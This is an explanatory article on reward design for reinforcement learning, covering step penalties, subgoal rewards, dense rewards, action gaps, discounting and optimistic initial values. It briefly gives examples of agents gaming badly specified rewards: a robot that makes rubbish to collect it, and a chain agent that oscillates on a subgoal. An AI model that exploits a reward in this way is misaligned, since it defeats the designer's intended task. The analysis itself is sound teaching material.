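# Three rules for designing rewards in reinforcement learning: penalise each step, raise subgoal rewards towards the goal, and take care with dense rewards

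## Rewards, learning speed and the three rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total reward. A human designer usually writes the reward function, and has a lot of freedom in doing so, because many different reward functions make the same behaviour the best one. However, the agent learns faster with some of these functions than with others, and some functions that look sensible favour a behaviour other than the intended one.

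### A small grid world

A standard teaching example, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, is a grid three cells high and four cells wide, with a wall in one of the middle cells. The goal is in the top right corner, with lava directly beneath it, and the agent starts at the bottom left. Each cell the agent can stand in is a state, and the four moves (up, down, left, right) are its actions. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) uses a slippery version, where the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slides to each side of it with probability 0.1.

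The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends when the agent reaches the goal or the lava, and the agent then goes back to the start for the next attempt. Experimenters often add a time limit.

The usual rewards for this grid are −0.04 for each ordinary step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

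G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The shortest route has five moves, so the agent receives four step penalties and then the +1. With γ = 0.9 and no slipping, the return is −0.04 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.9⁴, or about 0.52. A seven-move route returns about 0.34. The shorter route would have the higher return even without the penalty, because discounting reduces a later +1 more. But with no penalty and γ = 1, every route that ends at the goal returns exactly 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer a shorter one.

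So the discount factor helps to define the task. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) computed the best routes on a much larger grid with a cliff along the bottom edge and a wind that occasionally pushes the agent towards it. With the same rewards, the best route is long and keeps well away from the cliff at γ = 0.5, but is shorter and riskier at γ = 0.99.

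### How the agent learns from a step

Most of the small experiments on reward design use Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. That number, the Q-value, is the agent's estimate of the return from taking the action in that state and acting well afterwards. Each move changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

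Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the old estimate.

Suppose the agent stands two cells to the left of the goal and moves right. Its old estimate for that move is 0.20, the reward is −0.04, and the best Q-value in the new cell is 0.80. With γ = 0.9, the target value is −0.04 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.68, which is 0.48 above the old estimate. With α = 0.5, the agent makes up half the difference, so the Q-value for the move becomes 0.44. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability it picks at random so that it keeps trying alternatives.

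Much of the argument about step penalties comes from their effect at the start of training, when the table is filled with zeros. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, every reward and estimate is 0, so the bracket is 0 and nothing changes until the agent reaches the goal by chance. Even then, only the last move before the goal gains any value. The move before that gains some on a later pass, and the estimates fill in backwards from there. With a penalty of −1 per step, the first move lowers an entry, to −0.5 if α is 0.5, and the agent's next choice in that cell will be a move it has not tried.

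Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is normally a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The agent runs it for a batch of episodes and compares the result of each action with a baseline, an estimate of the return expected from that state. Training then raises the probability of actions that did better than the baseline and lowers the rest. The best-known example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. PPO clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, commonly at 20% above or below 1, which removes the incentive to change the probability far in a single round. Policy-gradient methods do not choose actions by finding the highest value in a table, so a step penalty does not steer them towards untried actions in the way just described. If every episode in a batch fails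 and earns the same return, there is very little to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

### The three rules

Sowerby and colleagues, then all at Brown University, put out their short paper in May 2022. They wrote a program that computes good rewards for a given task, compared its output with simpler rewards on a chain of 60 states, and drew three pieces of advice:

1. Penalise each step. A fixed cost per step until the episode ends teaches faster than a reward for reaching the goal and nothing before it.
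2. If there are rewards for subgoals, meaning intermediate states on the way, make them rise as the goal gets closer.
3. Take care with dense rewards. Giving every state its own reward helps only if the designer chooses the values well.

The advice on step penalties was not new. Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons had analysed the same contrast in 1993, and the 2022 paper presents its own result as a replication. The evidence was also narrow. It came from Q-learning in tiny environments and preliminary runs with one other algorithm, R-max. The paper takes the R-max runs as a hint that the results are "much more general", but they are weak support for such a broad claim.

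All three rules are meant to speed up learning. They assume that the reward is already correct, meaning that the policy with the highest return is the one the designer wanted. In practice, a reward can speed up learning and still fail this condition. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calls a reward informative if it speeds up learning, and says it has invariance if the best policy under the new reward is still a best policy under the original one. A robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it collects may learn to make more rubbish, which is a failure of invariance however fast it learns. In Devidze's comparison of techniques, a plain reward for success has invariance but is not informative, hand-made subgoal rewards are informative but lack invariance, and potential-based shaping, which adds rewards using a particular formula, has both properties.

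Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions for the small grid, each giving every state a value between −1 and 1. Only some 5,000 of them, 0.05%, made the target policy the best one, and even those differed a great deal in how quickly Q-learning reached it. Over 100,000 steps, the agent preferred the right action 83,666 times with the usual rewards (−0.04, +1 and −1) and 88,364 times with a set that the program computed (about −0.02, +0.61 and −1). The computed rewards reduced the number of wrong preferences by more than a quarter, although both sets define the same behaviour as best.

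Random rewards are mostly wrong, and sensible-looking ones can be wrong too. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) tries −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary step and 0 for the goal on the same grid, with γ = 0.9. The order is right, with lava worst and the goal best, but an agent in the bottom right corner, just below the lava, gets a higher return by stepping into it. That gives −1 and ends the episode. Walking round to the goal takes four moves and, even without a slip, gives −0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), about −2.44.

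They then drew 1,000 random rewards that all ranked lava lowest, then an ordinary step, then the goal. For 90.5% of them, the policy that maximised the reward was worse than some other policy, which was at least as likely to have reached the goal by any given moment, no more likely to have hit the lava, and strictly better on one of these measures at some moment. A designer who penalises each step therefore still has to set the right size of penalty relative to the other rewards.

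### Is a step penalty sparse or dense?

People who work on reinforcement learning often describe rewards as sparse or dense, but they disagree on what the words mean. The step penalty is hard to classify. It is non-zero in every state, so by that measure it seems dense, but it is also the same in every state, so it doesn't show whether a step went towards the goal or away from it.

Sowerby and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a step penalty is a dense or a sparse reward. Their abstract describes a dense reward as one that is "nonzero on every state", which would include a step penalty, but their results section puts step-penalty rewards among the sparse ones. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vasan, Wang and colleagues call a constant −1 "an extreme form of sparse reward", since the value never changes and the agent can only tell a good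 episode from a bad one by the total. *Effects of sparse rewards of different magnitudes in the speed of learning* (2020) also treats a reward of −1 until the goal and 0 at the goal as sparse.

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) observe in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that only a handful of the studies that blame sparse rewards for a problem's difficulty define the term. They define the base reward as the one that most transitions between states give, and a task's density as the share of transitions that give a higher reward. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the base reward is −0.04 and only the moves into the goal give more, so the task is sparse. If every step, including the last, has a penalty of 1, no transition gives more than the base reward and the density is zero. Their definition of sparse requires a density above zero, so read strictly it excludes this task, though it is clearly meant to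 include it.

Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn take the opposite view. They use "sparse" only for a +1 at the goal and describe −1 per step as a signal on every transition. They support this distinction with an experiment on an altered version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The learner was a deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. Sending the car back to the start at random moments sped up learning under the +1 reward, because the car then found the goal more often. Under the step penalty, the learning curves with and without these resets mostly overlapped, so finding the goal was apparently no longer what limited learning.

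At least in Q-learning that starts from a table of zeros, a step penalty records what the agent has already tried, which a goal reward does not. It holds no information about where the goal is. It is more useful to call a reward sparse if it is the same for every step before the goal, and dense if it varies. By that definition a uniform step penalty is sparse, although it is never zero. A dense reward differs from state to state so that single steps give a signal of progress, though possibly a bad one, as when a robot arm earns more the closer its fingertip is to the target.

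How sparse or dense the rewards are doesn't measure how hard a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small environment with 101 transitions, three of them into the goal, and then disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones, which raised the reward density from 3/101 to as much as 3/97. An agent moving at random for 200,000 steps reached the goal less often as the density rose, because the disabled transitions were useful for getting there.

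### Measuring learning speed

Researchers who compare rewards need a measure of success that does not depend on the rewards. The return, the obvious measure in reinforcement learning, is nearly useless for this purpose. Without discounting, the same five-move walk across the grid has a return of +1 under a goal reward and −5 under a penalty of 1 per move.

Sowerby and colleagues count correct actions. At each time step t they check whether the action with the highest Q-value in the current state sₜ is the one that the target policy π⁺ would choose, and they add up the matches:

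correct actions = number of steps t with argmaxₐ Q(sₜ, a) = π⁺(sₜ)

This directly measures how soon the agent's preferences match the target policy. It requires knowing that policy in advance, which is easy on a small grid and usually impossible on a robot. It also counts only the states the agent visits, so an agent that lingers where it already prefers the right move can score well without making progress.

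Other experiments use cruder measures. One is the number of steps before the agent first reaches the goal, which mostly tests exploration. Another is the success rate, the share of episodes or training runs that succeed. Molinghen and Lenaerts report it as an exit rate, and in Mountain Car the resetting study reports the share of its 2,048 runs in which the learned policy gets out of the valley within 200 steps. A third measures the quality of the final policy by the number of steps it needs after training, with random exploration switched off.

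The reward that gives the fastest learning may not produce the best final policy. In the grid, an agent trained with reward A might reach the goal in every episode after 2,000 training steps, but always by a nine-move detour. With reward B, it might need 5,000 training steps to reach the goal reliably, but then take the five-move route. Someone comparing success rates at 3,000 steps would recommend A, even though B produces the better final policy. Vasan and colleagues found a similar conflict with a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. A reward based on distance to the target gave the fastest learning, and a constant −1 per step gave the slowest and most erratic. But the policies trained with the −1 reward reached the target about three times faster on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one.

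## The chain experiment behind the rules

Sowerby and colleagues wanted to find out why some correct reward functions lead to faster learning than others, so they ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of the roughly 5,000 correct ones from their random search. They averaged the number of correct actions over 1,000 runs and looked for properties of the reward function that would predict this average. They chose two, the action gap and the subjective discount, and built their reward-designing program around them.

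### The action gap

The action gap of a state is the difference in value between its best and second-best actions. If moving right is worth 0.50 and moving left is worth 0.40, the gap is 0.10.

Farahmand (2011) introduced the action gap in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* to explain why agents often act almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. With two actions, the agent picks the right one once the error in each estimate is less than half the gap. In the example, moving right still has the higher Q-value if both estimates are off by less than 0.05. On a simulated chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the error in the values after k rounds of computation shrank roughly as γᵏ, but the loss from acting on those values shrank much faster, at about γ^(1.85k).

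A small gap between the values of two actions leaves less room for estimation error. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) imagine an agent that can eat cake, for a reward of 1 and a 50% chance of entering a bad state permanently, or abstain and get nothing. Abstaining is better by a tiny amount ε, so an estimate that is off by ε can make the agent eat cake every time. They changed the learning rule so that the value of eating cake is the value of eating it repeatedly until the agent enters the bad state, rather than just once. This widens the gap to ε/(1 − γ/2), nearly double at γ = 0.95, without changing the value of abstaining. Rules of this kind clearly improved a deep Q-network on Atari games. However, the rewards stayed the same, so these results don't show that a designer can get the same benefit by changing rewards.

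Farahmand also points out that when the gap is very small, an agent that picks the wrong action loses very little return. The count of correct actions doesn't reflect this, because it falls by one for each wrong preference, whether the agent would lose 0.002 or 0.2 of the return.

### The subjective discount

Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 0.6 on its next step, or skip it and collect 1 three steps later. Waiting is better if γ³ is above 0.6, so the discount factor γ must be above about 0.84. If the task's own discount factor is 0.95 and the agent is meant to wait, this reward encourages waiting at every discount factor from about 0.84 up to 0.95. The reward's subjective discount is therefore about 0.84.

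The subjective discount γ̃ of a reward function is the smallest discount factor for which the target policy is optimal at that value and at every value up to the task's own γ. The agent always learns with γ, and γ̃ only describes how far ahead an agent would need to look for the reward to lead it to the target policy.

Among the random rewards on the grid, those with a lower subjective discount tended to produce more correct actions. The lowest subjective discount that random search reached was around 0.55.

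The use of two discount factors comes from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, and had a planner compute a policy from a model estimated from limited data. They judged every policy at a discount factor of 0.99, but with little data the planner did better if it planned with a lower one. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data. Their explanation is that a low discount factor leaves fewer policies that could be best (at zero, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward), so the planner is less likely to fit noise in the data.

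Sowerby and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the grid, where an intermediate subjective discount gave the fastest learning. They suggest that the same mechanism is responsible, but it may not be, because Jiang and colleagues' planner used the lower discount factor and the Q-learning agent on the grid did not. In their poster for the paper, Sowerby and colleagues mention a trade-off between the action gap and the subjective discount. This suggests a simpler explanation, which is that rewards with the lowest subjective discount may have had action gaps that were too small.

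### Computing a reward

The program works backwards from a target policy to a reward. The designer chooses a set of features, which on the grid are ordinary cells, the goal and the lava. Each feature i gets one reward, R(i). For every state s, the program computes D(s, i), the expected number of times the agent meets feature i if it starts in s and follows the target policy, with later visits discounted. The value of the state is the sum of D(s, i) × R(i) over the features. Dₐ(s, i) is the same count for an agent that first takes some other action a and then follows the target policy.

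These values are simple weighted sums of the unknown rewards, so finding good rewards is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It looks for the rewards R(i) and the margin δ that make δ as large as possible, under three constraints:

Σ D(s, i) R(i) ≥ Σ Dₐ(s, i) R(i) + δ

Σ D̃(s, i) R(i) ≥ Σ D̃ₐ(s, i) R(i) + δ

−1 ≤ R(i) ≤ 1

The top line requires the target action to beat every other action by at least δ in every state, at the task's own discount factor. The middle line requires the same with counts computed at a smaller discount factor γ̃. The bottom line limits the size of the rewards. Without this limit, doubling every reward would double δ, so δ would have no maximum.

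*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's paper about inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, had already given the conditions under which a reward makes a given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies those conditions for any policy, because all policies are then equally good (Brown University course slides, 2024). Maximising the margin δ rules out such useless answers by favouring rewards under which the target action is strictly better than the others.

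The linear program takes γ̃ as given, so Sowerby and colleagues ran a binary search to find the smallest workable value. They required δ to be at least 0.01, because otherwise the gap could shrink to zero as γ̃ fell. On the grid, they reduced the subjective discount to nearly zero. One weakness is that the program checks the target policy only at γ̃ and γ, although the definition of the subjective discount covers every value in between.

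A more serious limitation is that the designer must know the target policy and the exact probabilities of moving from state to state, since every D depends on both. A designer who knows both doesn't need reinforcement learning to find the policy. The program is more useful for seeing what good rewards look like in a small task, in the hope that the pattern carries over to tasks where nobody can compute them. Zhou and colleagues, an overlapping team, later proposed a general family of rewards in *Tiered Reward*.

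### Step penalty against goal reward

The chain is a row of 60 states. The agent starts at the left end, the goal is at the right end, and the two actions move the agent one state left or right without slipping. The discount factor is 0.95. Sowerby and colleagues compared a goal reward of +1, a penalty of 1 per step, and a combination of the two, which they call "combo".

They report action gaps of about 0.0024 for the goal reward, 0.0485 for the step penalty and 0.0509 for the combination. These are the gaps at the start, where they are smallest, and they are easy to derive. The paper attaches rewards to states and counts the current state's own reward first, so a +1 that is 59 moves away is worth γ⁵⁹, or 0.0485. If the agent first moves left, it bumps into the end of the chain and gets the +1 one step later, which is worth γ⁶⁰. The difference is

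γ⁵⁹ − γ⁶⁰ = γ⁵⁹(1 − γ) = 0.0024

With a step penalty, the wasted move means 60 penalties in place of 59. The extra one comes at the end and counts for γ⁵⁹, so the gap is 0.0485. With a reward g for the goal and c for every other state, the gap at the start is

γ⁵⁹ [(1 − γ)g − c]

This also shows why the linear program's solution combines a goal reward with a step penalty. The gap is largest when g is as high and c as low as possible, so g = +1 and c = −1. The goal reward contributes 0.05 to the bracket and the penalty contributes 1, so adding the goal reward to the step penalty increases the gap by just 5%.

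The subjective discount is 0.9249 for the step penalty and 0.9238 for the combination. According to the paper, the goal reward has no subjective discount because its gap is below the 0.01 minimum even at the task's own discount factor. Sowerby and colleagues expected the step penalty and the combination to perform similarly and both to beat the goal reward, and the Q-learning runs matched this prediction.

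The result supports the first rule, but the action gap is a poor explanation for it. The gaps for the step penalty and the goal reward differ by exactly the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here, and this is true in every state. With d moves left, the goal reward gives a state the value γᵈ, and the step penalty gives it

−(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ) = 20γᵈ − 20

The step-penalty values are the goal-reward values multiplied by 20 and then lowered by 20. The multiplication doesn't change the choices of a Q-learning agent that starts from a table of zeros, because every entry is 20 times larger throughout training and the entries stay in the same order. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, the agent would learn exactly as fast as with a penalty of 1, even though the gap at the start is only 0.0024, the same as with the goal reward, and so fails the 0.01 minimum.

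Some experimental evidence supports this too. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) studied a similar chain with 50 states. Learning hardly changed when they multiplied all rewards, and therefore the action gaps, by 100, or when they added rewards that raised every value by 100. However, they updated every state and action in turn, so the agent did not have to explore.

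van Seijen and colleagues put the blame on gaps that differ too much in size from one state to another, which causes trouble when the agent approximates its values and does not store each one separately. That doesn't explain the result on the 60-state chain either. The gap is about 38 times larger one move from the goal than at the start, but this ratio is the same for the goal reward and the step penalty.

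The remaining change lowers the true values by 20, which puts them below the zeros in a new table and so steers the agent towards untried actions. Koenig and Simmons gave the same reason for the much better worst-case learning times they proved for step penalties. If this explanation is correct, the initial values matter a great deal, but Sowerby and colleagues do not report them for their own runs, nor do they report the learning rate or the amount of random exploration.

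### Subgoals every three states

For the second rule, Sowerby and colleagues put 19 subgoals on the chain, one at every third state. They kept the rewards of +1 at the goal and −1 on ordinary states, and looked for a single reward r that all the subgoals could share. They used −0.7, which is only a little higher than the reward on an ordinary state.

The reward has to be this low because the agent can step off a subgoal and straight back onto it. Take the first subgoal, at state 3, which is 57 moves from the goal. An agent that goes back and forth there receives r, −1, r, −1 and so on for ever, which is worth (r − γ)/(1 − γ²). An agent that walks on receives r, −1, −1, r, −1, −1 and so on until it reaches the goal. The paper does not show the comparison, but with this layout the values are:

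| Subgoal reward | Walking on to the goal | Stepping back and forth |
|---|---:|---:|
| −0.7 | −16.88 | −16.92 |
| −0.6 | −16.22 | −15.90 |

At −0.7, walking on is slightly better, but at −0.6 the agent does better by never leaving the subgoal for more than a step, even though both rewards are negative and the reward for reaching the goal is +1.

To see why, compare both options with an endless series of −1s, which is worth −20 with discounting. Each visit to a subgoal improves on that by 1 + r before discounting. Going back and forth visits a subgoal every second step, while walking on visits one every third step. After discounting, these visits add 10.26 × (1 + r) for going back and forth and 6.63 × (1 + r) for walking on. Walking on also ends the penalties and earns the +1, but the goal is 57 moves away, so this adds only about 1.13. The two options are equal when r is about −0.69.

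So −0.7 is barely low enough. The smallest action gap on the chain is then about 0.004, and at a discount factor just under 0.95 the agent would prefer to go back and forth. This probably also explains why Sowerby and colleagues report a subjective discount of 0.9510 for the constant subgoal reward, which is higher than the task's own 0.95. Their definition does not allow this for a correct reward, since the subjective discount is the lowest value in a range that ends at 0.95. But the smallest gap reaches 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.9510, so they seem to have applied the minimum gap and searched past the end of the range. The goal reward missed the same minimum, but for that reward they reported no subjective discount. Without the minimum, the figure for the constant subgoal reward would be about 0.949.

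The linear program could set each of the 19 subgoal rewards separately, and it made them rise towards the goal. This brought the subjective discount down to 0.8232, and Q-learning was significantly faster than with the constant −0.7. Sowerby and colleagues say that the increase offsets the effect of discounting and keeps the agent moving, and compare it to an annual pay rise. It also makes going back and forth less attractive, because the agent only gets the same reward again, while the next subgoal has a higher one.

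The combination of goal reward and step penalty, with no subgoal rewards, also beat the constant −0.7. This is good evidence that badly chosen subgoal rewards can be worse than none. It is weaker evidence that subgoal rewards need to rise, because a constant so close to the limit was easy to beat. The combination is equivalent to a constant subgoal reward of r = −1, and there are many other values between −1 and −0.7. With r = −0.9, for example, the smallest gap on the chain would be about 0.075, larger than the combination's 0.051. The subjective discount would be about 0.93, well below 0.9510 but still far above the rising profile's 0.8232. Sowerby and colleagues report no run with such a value, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rise and how much from avoiding a bad constant.

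### A separate reward for every state

Finally, Sowerby and colleagues gave every state on the chain its own reward and used the linear program to set all the values. The subjective discount fell to 0.2128. Jiang and colleagues mention a common formula for converting a discount factor γ into a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). By that measure, an agent needs to look about 13 steps ahead with the combination, about six with the rising subgoal rewards, and little more than one with this dense reward.

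All the rewards before the goal are negative. If they were positive, the agent could collect more reward by staying on the chain than by reaching the goal. For example, at γ = 0.95, an agent that moved for ever between two neighbouring states with rewards of +0.1 each would get a discounted return of 2, compared with the single +1 for reaching the goal.

The program also produced a jagged reward profile rather than a straight line. Sowerby and colleagues explain that this shape allows the largest possible increases from state to state within the permitted range. A steady climb from −1 to 0 over the 59 states before the goal would add only about 0.017 per state, which is hard to notice.

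The researchers compared this reward with another dense one, which they had chosen because its action gap was close to zero. The agent learned far more slowly with the second one. This shows that dense rewards can differ enormously in how fast an agent learns from them, but because the second one was picked to be bad, the comparison doesn't show how often a designer would make such a mistake by accident. The random search on the grid, where only about one function in 2,000 was correct, gives a better idea of this.

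The advice on subgoals and dense rewards is based entirely on this one chain, which has a single route to the goal, no randomness in the moves and evenly spaced subgoals. Sowerby and colleagues acknowledge that subtasks in natural problems can be uneven in length. The paper gives no figures for its R-max runs.

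## Theory of step penalties: initial values, traps and early endings

The theory behind the first rule predates the chain experiment by almost thirty years. In 1991, Steven Whitehead showed that Q-learning without prior knowledge can amount to a random walk until the agent first reaches the goal, and that the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Other researchers were getting good results with very similar agents at the time. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that a simple change to the rewards or initial values removes this exponential growth without changing the algorithm. Koenig and Simmons published a longer analysis in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996). Koenig's doctoral thesis, *Goal-Directed Acting with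 Incomplete Information* (1997), explains the argument step by step.

### Two random walks

If the only reward is at the goal and the value table starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then it picks its moves at random. How much this slows learning depends on what happens after a wrong move.

On a 60-state chain like the one Sowerby and colleagues used, a wrong move sets the agent back by only one state. An agent that moves left or right with equal probability, and stays put when it bumps into the left end, needs 59 × 60 = 3,540 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 59 by the direct route.

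Some paths have one correct action in each state and one that sends the agent back to the start. On such a path of 20 steps, reaching the goal by random choice is like tossing a coin until it lands heads 20 times in a row, which takes 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 tosses on average. The path is a third as long as the chain, but the search takes nearly 600 times longer. Koenig calls this kind of layout a reset state space. In his version, the start state has no wrong action, and the average is 3 × 2ⁿ⁻² − 2 steps for n states.

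The chain is therefore a mild test of the goal reward. If a step penalty helps even there, it should help far more in tasks where one mistake undoes a lot of progress.

A random walk is also the best case for this combination of reward and initial values. Koenig points out that a program that always breaks ties in the same order could circle forever. Replaying stored experience doesn't help before the first success either, since every stored reward is zero.

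### A trace with four states

A small reset task shows the effect of a step penalty. States 1, 2 and 3 lead to the goal. From state 1, the agent can only go forward. From states 2 and 3, it can go forward or back to state 1. Each step costs 1, γ and the learning rate are both 1, and all Q-values start at zero. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value and, to make the task as hard as possible, goes back when there is a tie.

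| Step | State | Q-values before the move (forward / back) | Move | New Q-value for that move |
|---:|---:|:---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / none | forward | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 / 0 | back | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 / none | forward | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 / −2 | forward | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 / 0 | back | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 / none | forward | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 7 | 2 | −1 / −2 | forward | −1 + 0 = −1 |
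| 8 | 3 | 0 / −2 | forward, to the goal | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The agent makes each mistake once and reaches the goal in eight steps. A random walk takes ten steps on average, with no upper limit.

The value of going back drops to −2 because the update adds the value of the next state, and state 1 is already at −1. Koenig also analyses a method that only counts how often the agent has tried each action and picks the least-tried one. With the same tie-breaking, it needs ten steps here and 1,572,862 on a reset path with 21 states. To avoid an exponential number of steps, the estimates have to reflect where each action leads as well as how often it has been tried.

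A Q-learning agent can still repeat a mistake on longer paths. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons trace an agent on a reset path with six states. It takes 21 steps and wastes two of them by going back from state 2 a second time, after both Q-values there have fallen to −2. A random walk would take 46 steps on average.

### The cubic bound

Koenig and Simmons proved that this version of Q-learning reaches the goal in O(n³) steps, meaning that the worst case grows no faster than the cube of the number of states n. The bound is cubic because, if no two actions in a state lead to the same place, there are at most about n² actions to try, and after each one the agent may need up to about n steps to reach another it hasn't tried.

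No other method that starts without knowledge of the task has a better worst-case growth rate. Koenig and Simmons describe a layout in which any such method, even one that builds a map of everything it has seen, can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, which is 1,540 for 21 states. A map can still help in particular cases. It saves the two wasted steps on the six-state path, and in one family of layouts it reduces the worst case from order n³ to order n².

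The proof assumes deterministic moves, a learning rate of 1 and a goal the agent can reach from wherever it ends up. It covers only the steps to the first success, and the agent may need many more to learn the shortest route.

Koenig did not extend the bound for Q-learning to actions with random outcomes, and he explains why. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state 2 steps from the goal or to one 10 steps away. Its true value is −7, counting the step itself. If the first few tries all lead to the distant state, the estimate can fall towards −11. An alternative worth −9 then looks better, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value may never return to the first action to correct the mistake. Occasional random choices prevent this but add steps. In some environments with random outcomes, even an agent that already acts optimally needs exponentially many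 steps on average, so no reward could make the search short.

### Optimism without punishment

The trace suggests that the penalty works by making tried actions look worse than untried ones. A goal reward has exactly the same effect if the table's initial values are high enough.

Take a task that ends only at the goal. The goal reward pays 0 for an ordinary move and 1 for the move into the goal. Let the step penalty be −1 for an ordinary move and 0 for the last one, so that it is always exactly 1 lower. Now suppose that at some point in training, the two tables satisfy

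Q_penalty = (Q_goal − 1)/(1 − γ)

for every state and action. Let M be the highest Q-value in the next state under the goal reward. After an ordinary move, the target under the goal reward is γM. Under the penalty it is

−1 + γ(M − 1)/(1 − γ) = (γM − 1)/(1 − γ)

which is what the formula gives for γM. For the move into the goal, the targets are 1 and 0, and the formula links those too. Both updates move the old entry by the same fraction α towards the target, so the relation still holds afterwards. If it holds at the start, it holds throughout training. The two agents rank their actions identically and, given the same random numbers, make the same moves.

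A penalty table filled with zeros corresponds to a goal-reward table filled with ones. With γ = 0.95, an agent that starts with the table of ones lowers an action's entry from 1 towards 0.95 the first time it tries that action, and then prefers the actions still at 1. It searches exactly as well as the penalised agent, although it never receives a negative reward.

Conversely, a goal-reward table of zeros corresponds to a penalty table filled with −20. The target for an ordinary move is then −1 + 0.95 × (−20) = −20, so the values don't change and the agent walks at random, even though it receives a reward of −1 for each step. Since the penalty is the same in both cases, the faster learning must come from optimistic initial values.

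Koenig derived a similar match for deterministic tasks with a learning rate of 1. If the last move also incurs the penalty of 1, the matching initial value is 1/γ, about 1.05 here, but he showed that starting at 1 gives the same cubic bound. The argument above also covers lower learning rates and non-deterministic tasks, but it requires a selection rule that depends only on the ranking of the Q-values, apart from occasional random moves. A rule that converts differences between Q-values into probabilities would behave differently, because the differences are 20 times larger under the penalty.

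With a step penalty alone, initial values of zero are optimistic everywhere, so the agent keeps testing untried actions. Combining a small penalty with a large goal reward, as in the usual rewards for the small grid (−0.04 per step and +1 at the goal), weakens this effect. Until the agent first reaches the goal, it receives only penalties and explores as it would with the penalty alone. Positive values then spread back from the goal, and untried actions, still valued at zero, begin to rank below the known route. The agent may settle on that route and depend on random moves to find a shorter one.

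### Constant shifts in deep Q-learning

A neural network has no table of Q-values to fill with ones, and its outputs usually start near zero. In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) suggested shifting the rewards to get the effect of optimistic initial values. Adding a constant b to every reward changes the true Q-values by b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a shift of −0.5 lowers them by 50, which makes outputs near zero very optimistic. A positive shift makes those outputs pessimistic.

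Sun and colleagues tested a reward shift of −0.5 with a deep Q-network on Mountain Car and four navigation tasks in MiniGrid's small grid worlds, with ten runs per method. The shifted version did better than the plain one. They also tried random network distillation, which gives the agent a bonus between 0 and 1 for unfamiliar states, and it made the network perform worse. They explain that a bonus that starts out positive everywhere acts like a positive shift, so an action looks unattractive until the agent has tried it and collected the bonus. When they subtracted 1.0 from the bonus, so that it was never positive, the network did better than the plain one, and subtracting 1.5 worked better still.

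Sun and colleagues also tested shifts with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces. They trained three Q-networks on the same experience with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random for each policy update. This method beat standard TD3 on all five simulated walking and running tasks. It also beat versions with three unshifted networks on most of them, so the gain did not come only from having more networks.

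In offline reinforcement learning, the effect reverses. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything out, so it never finds out that an untested action is worse than it looks. Positive shifts improved two standard offline algorithms and negative shifts harmed them. Penalising each step, as the first rule advises, may therefore make offline learning worse.

These experiments support the account based on initial values, which predicts both the improvement online and the harm offline. However, the results are learning curves and rankings, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. In a network, training on visited states also changes the estimates for similar unvisited ones, so the optimism can fade before the agent has tried everything. Sun and colleagues had no theory for choosing the constant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic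 Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trains an agent to adjust a genetic algorithm's settings, has since proposed a shift that adapts to the task.

Their formula also needs a correction for tasks that end. A shift of b/(1 − γ) assumes that the agent receives the extra b for ever. In an episode of n steps, it adds only

b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

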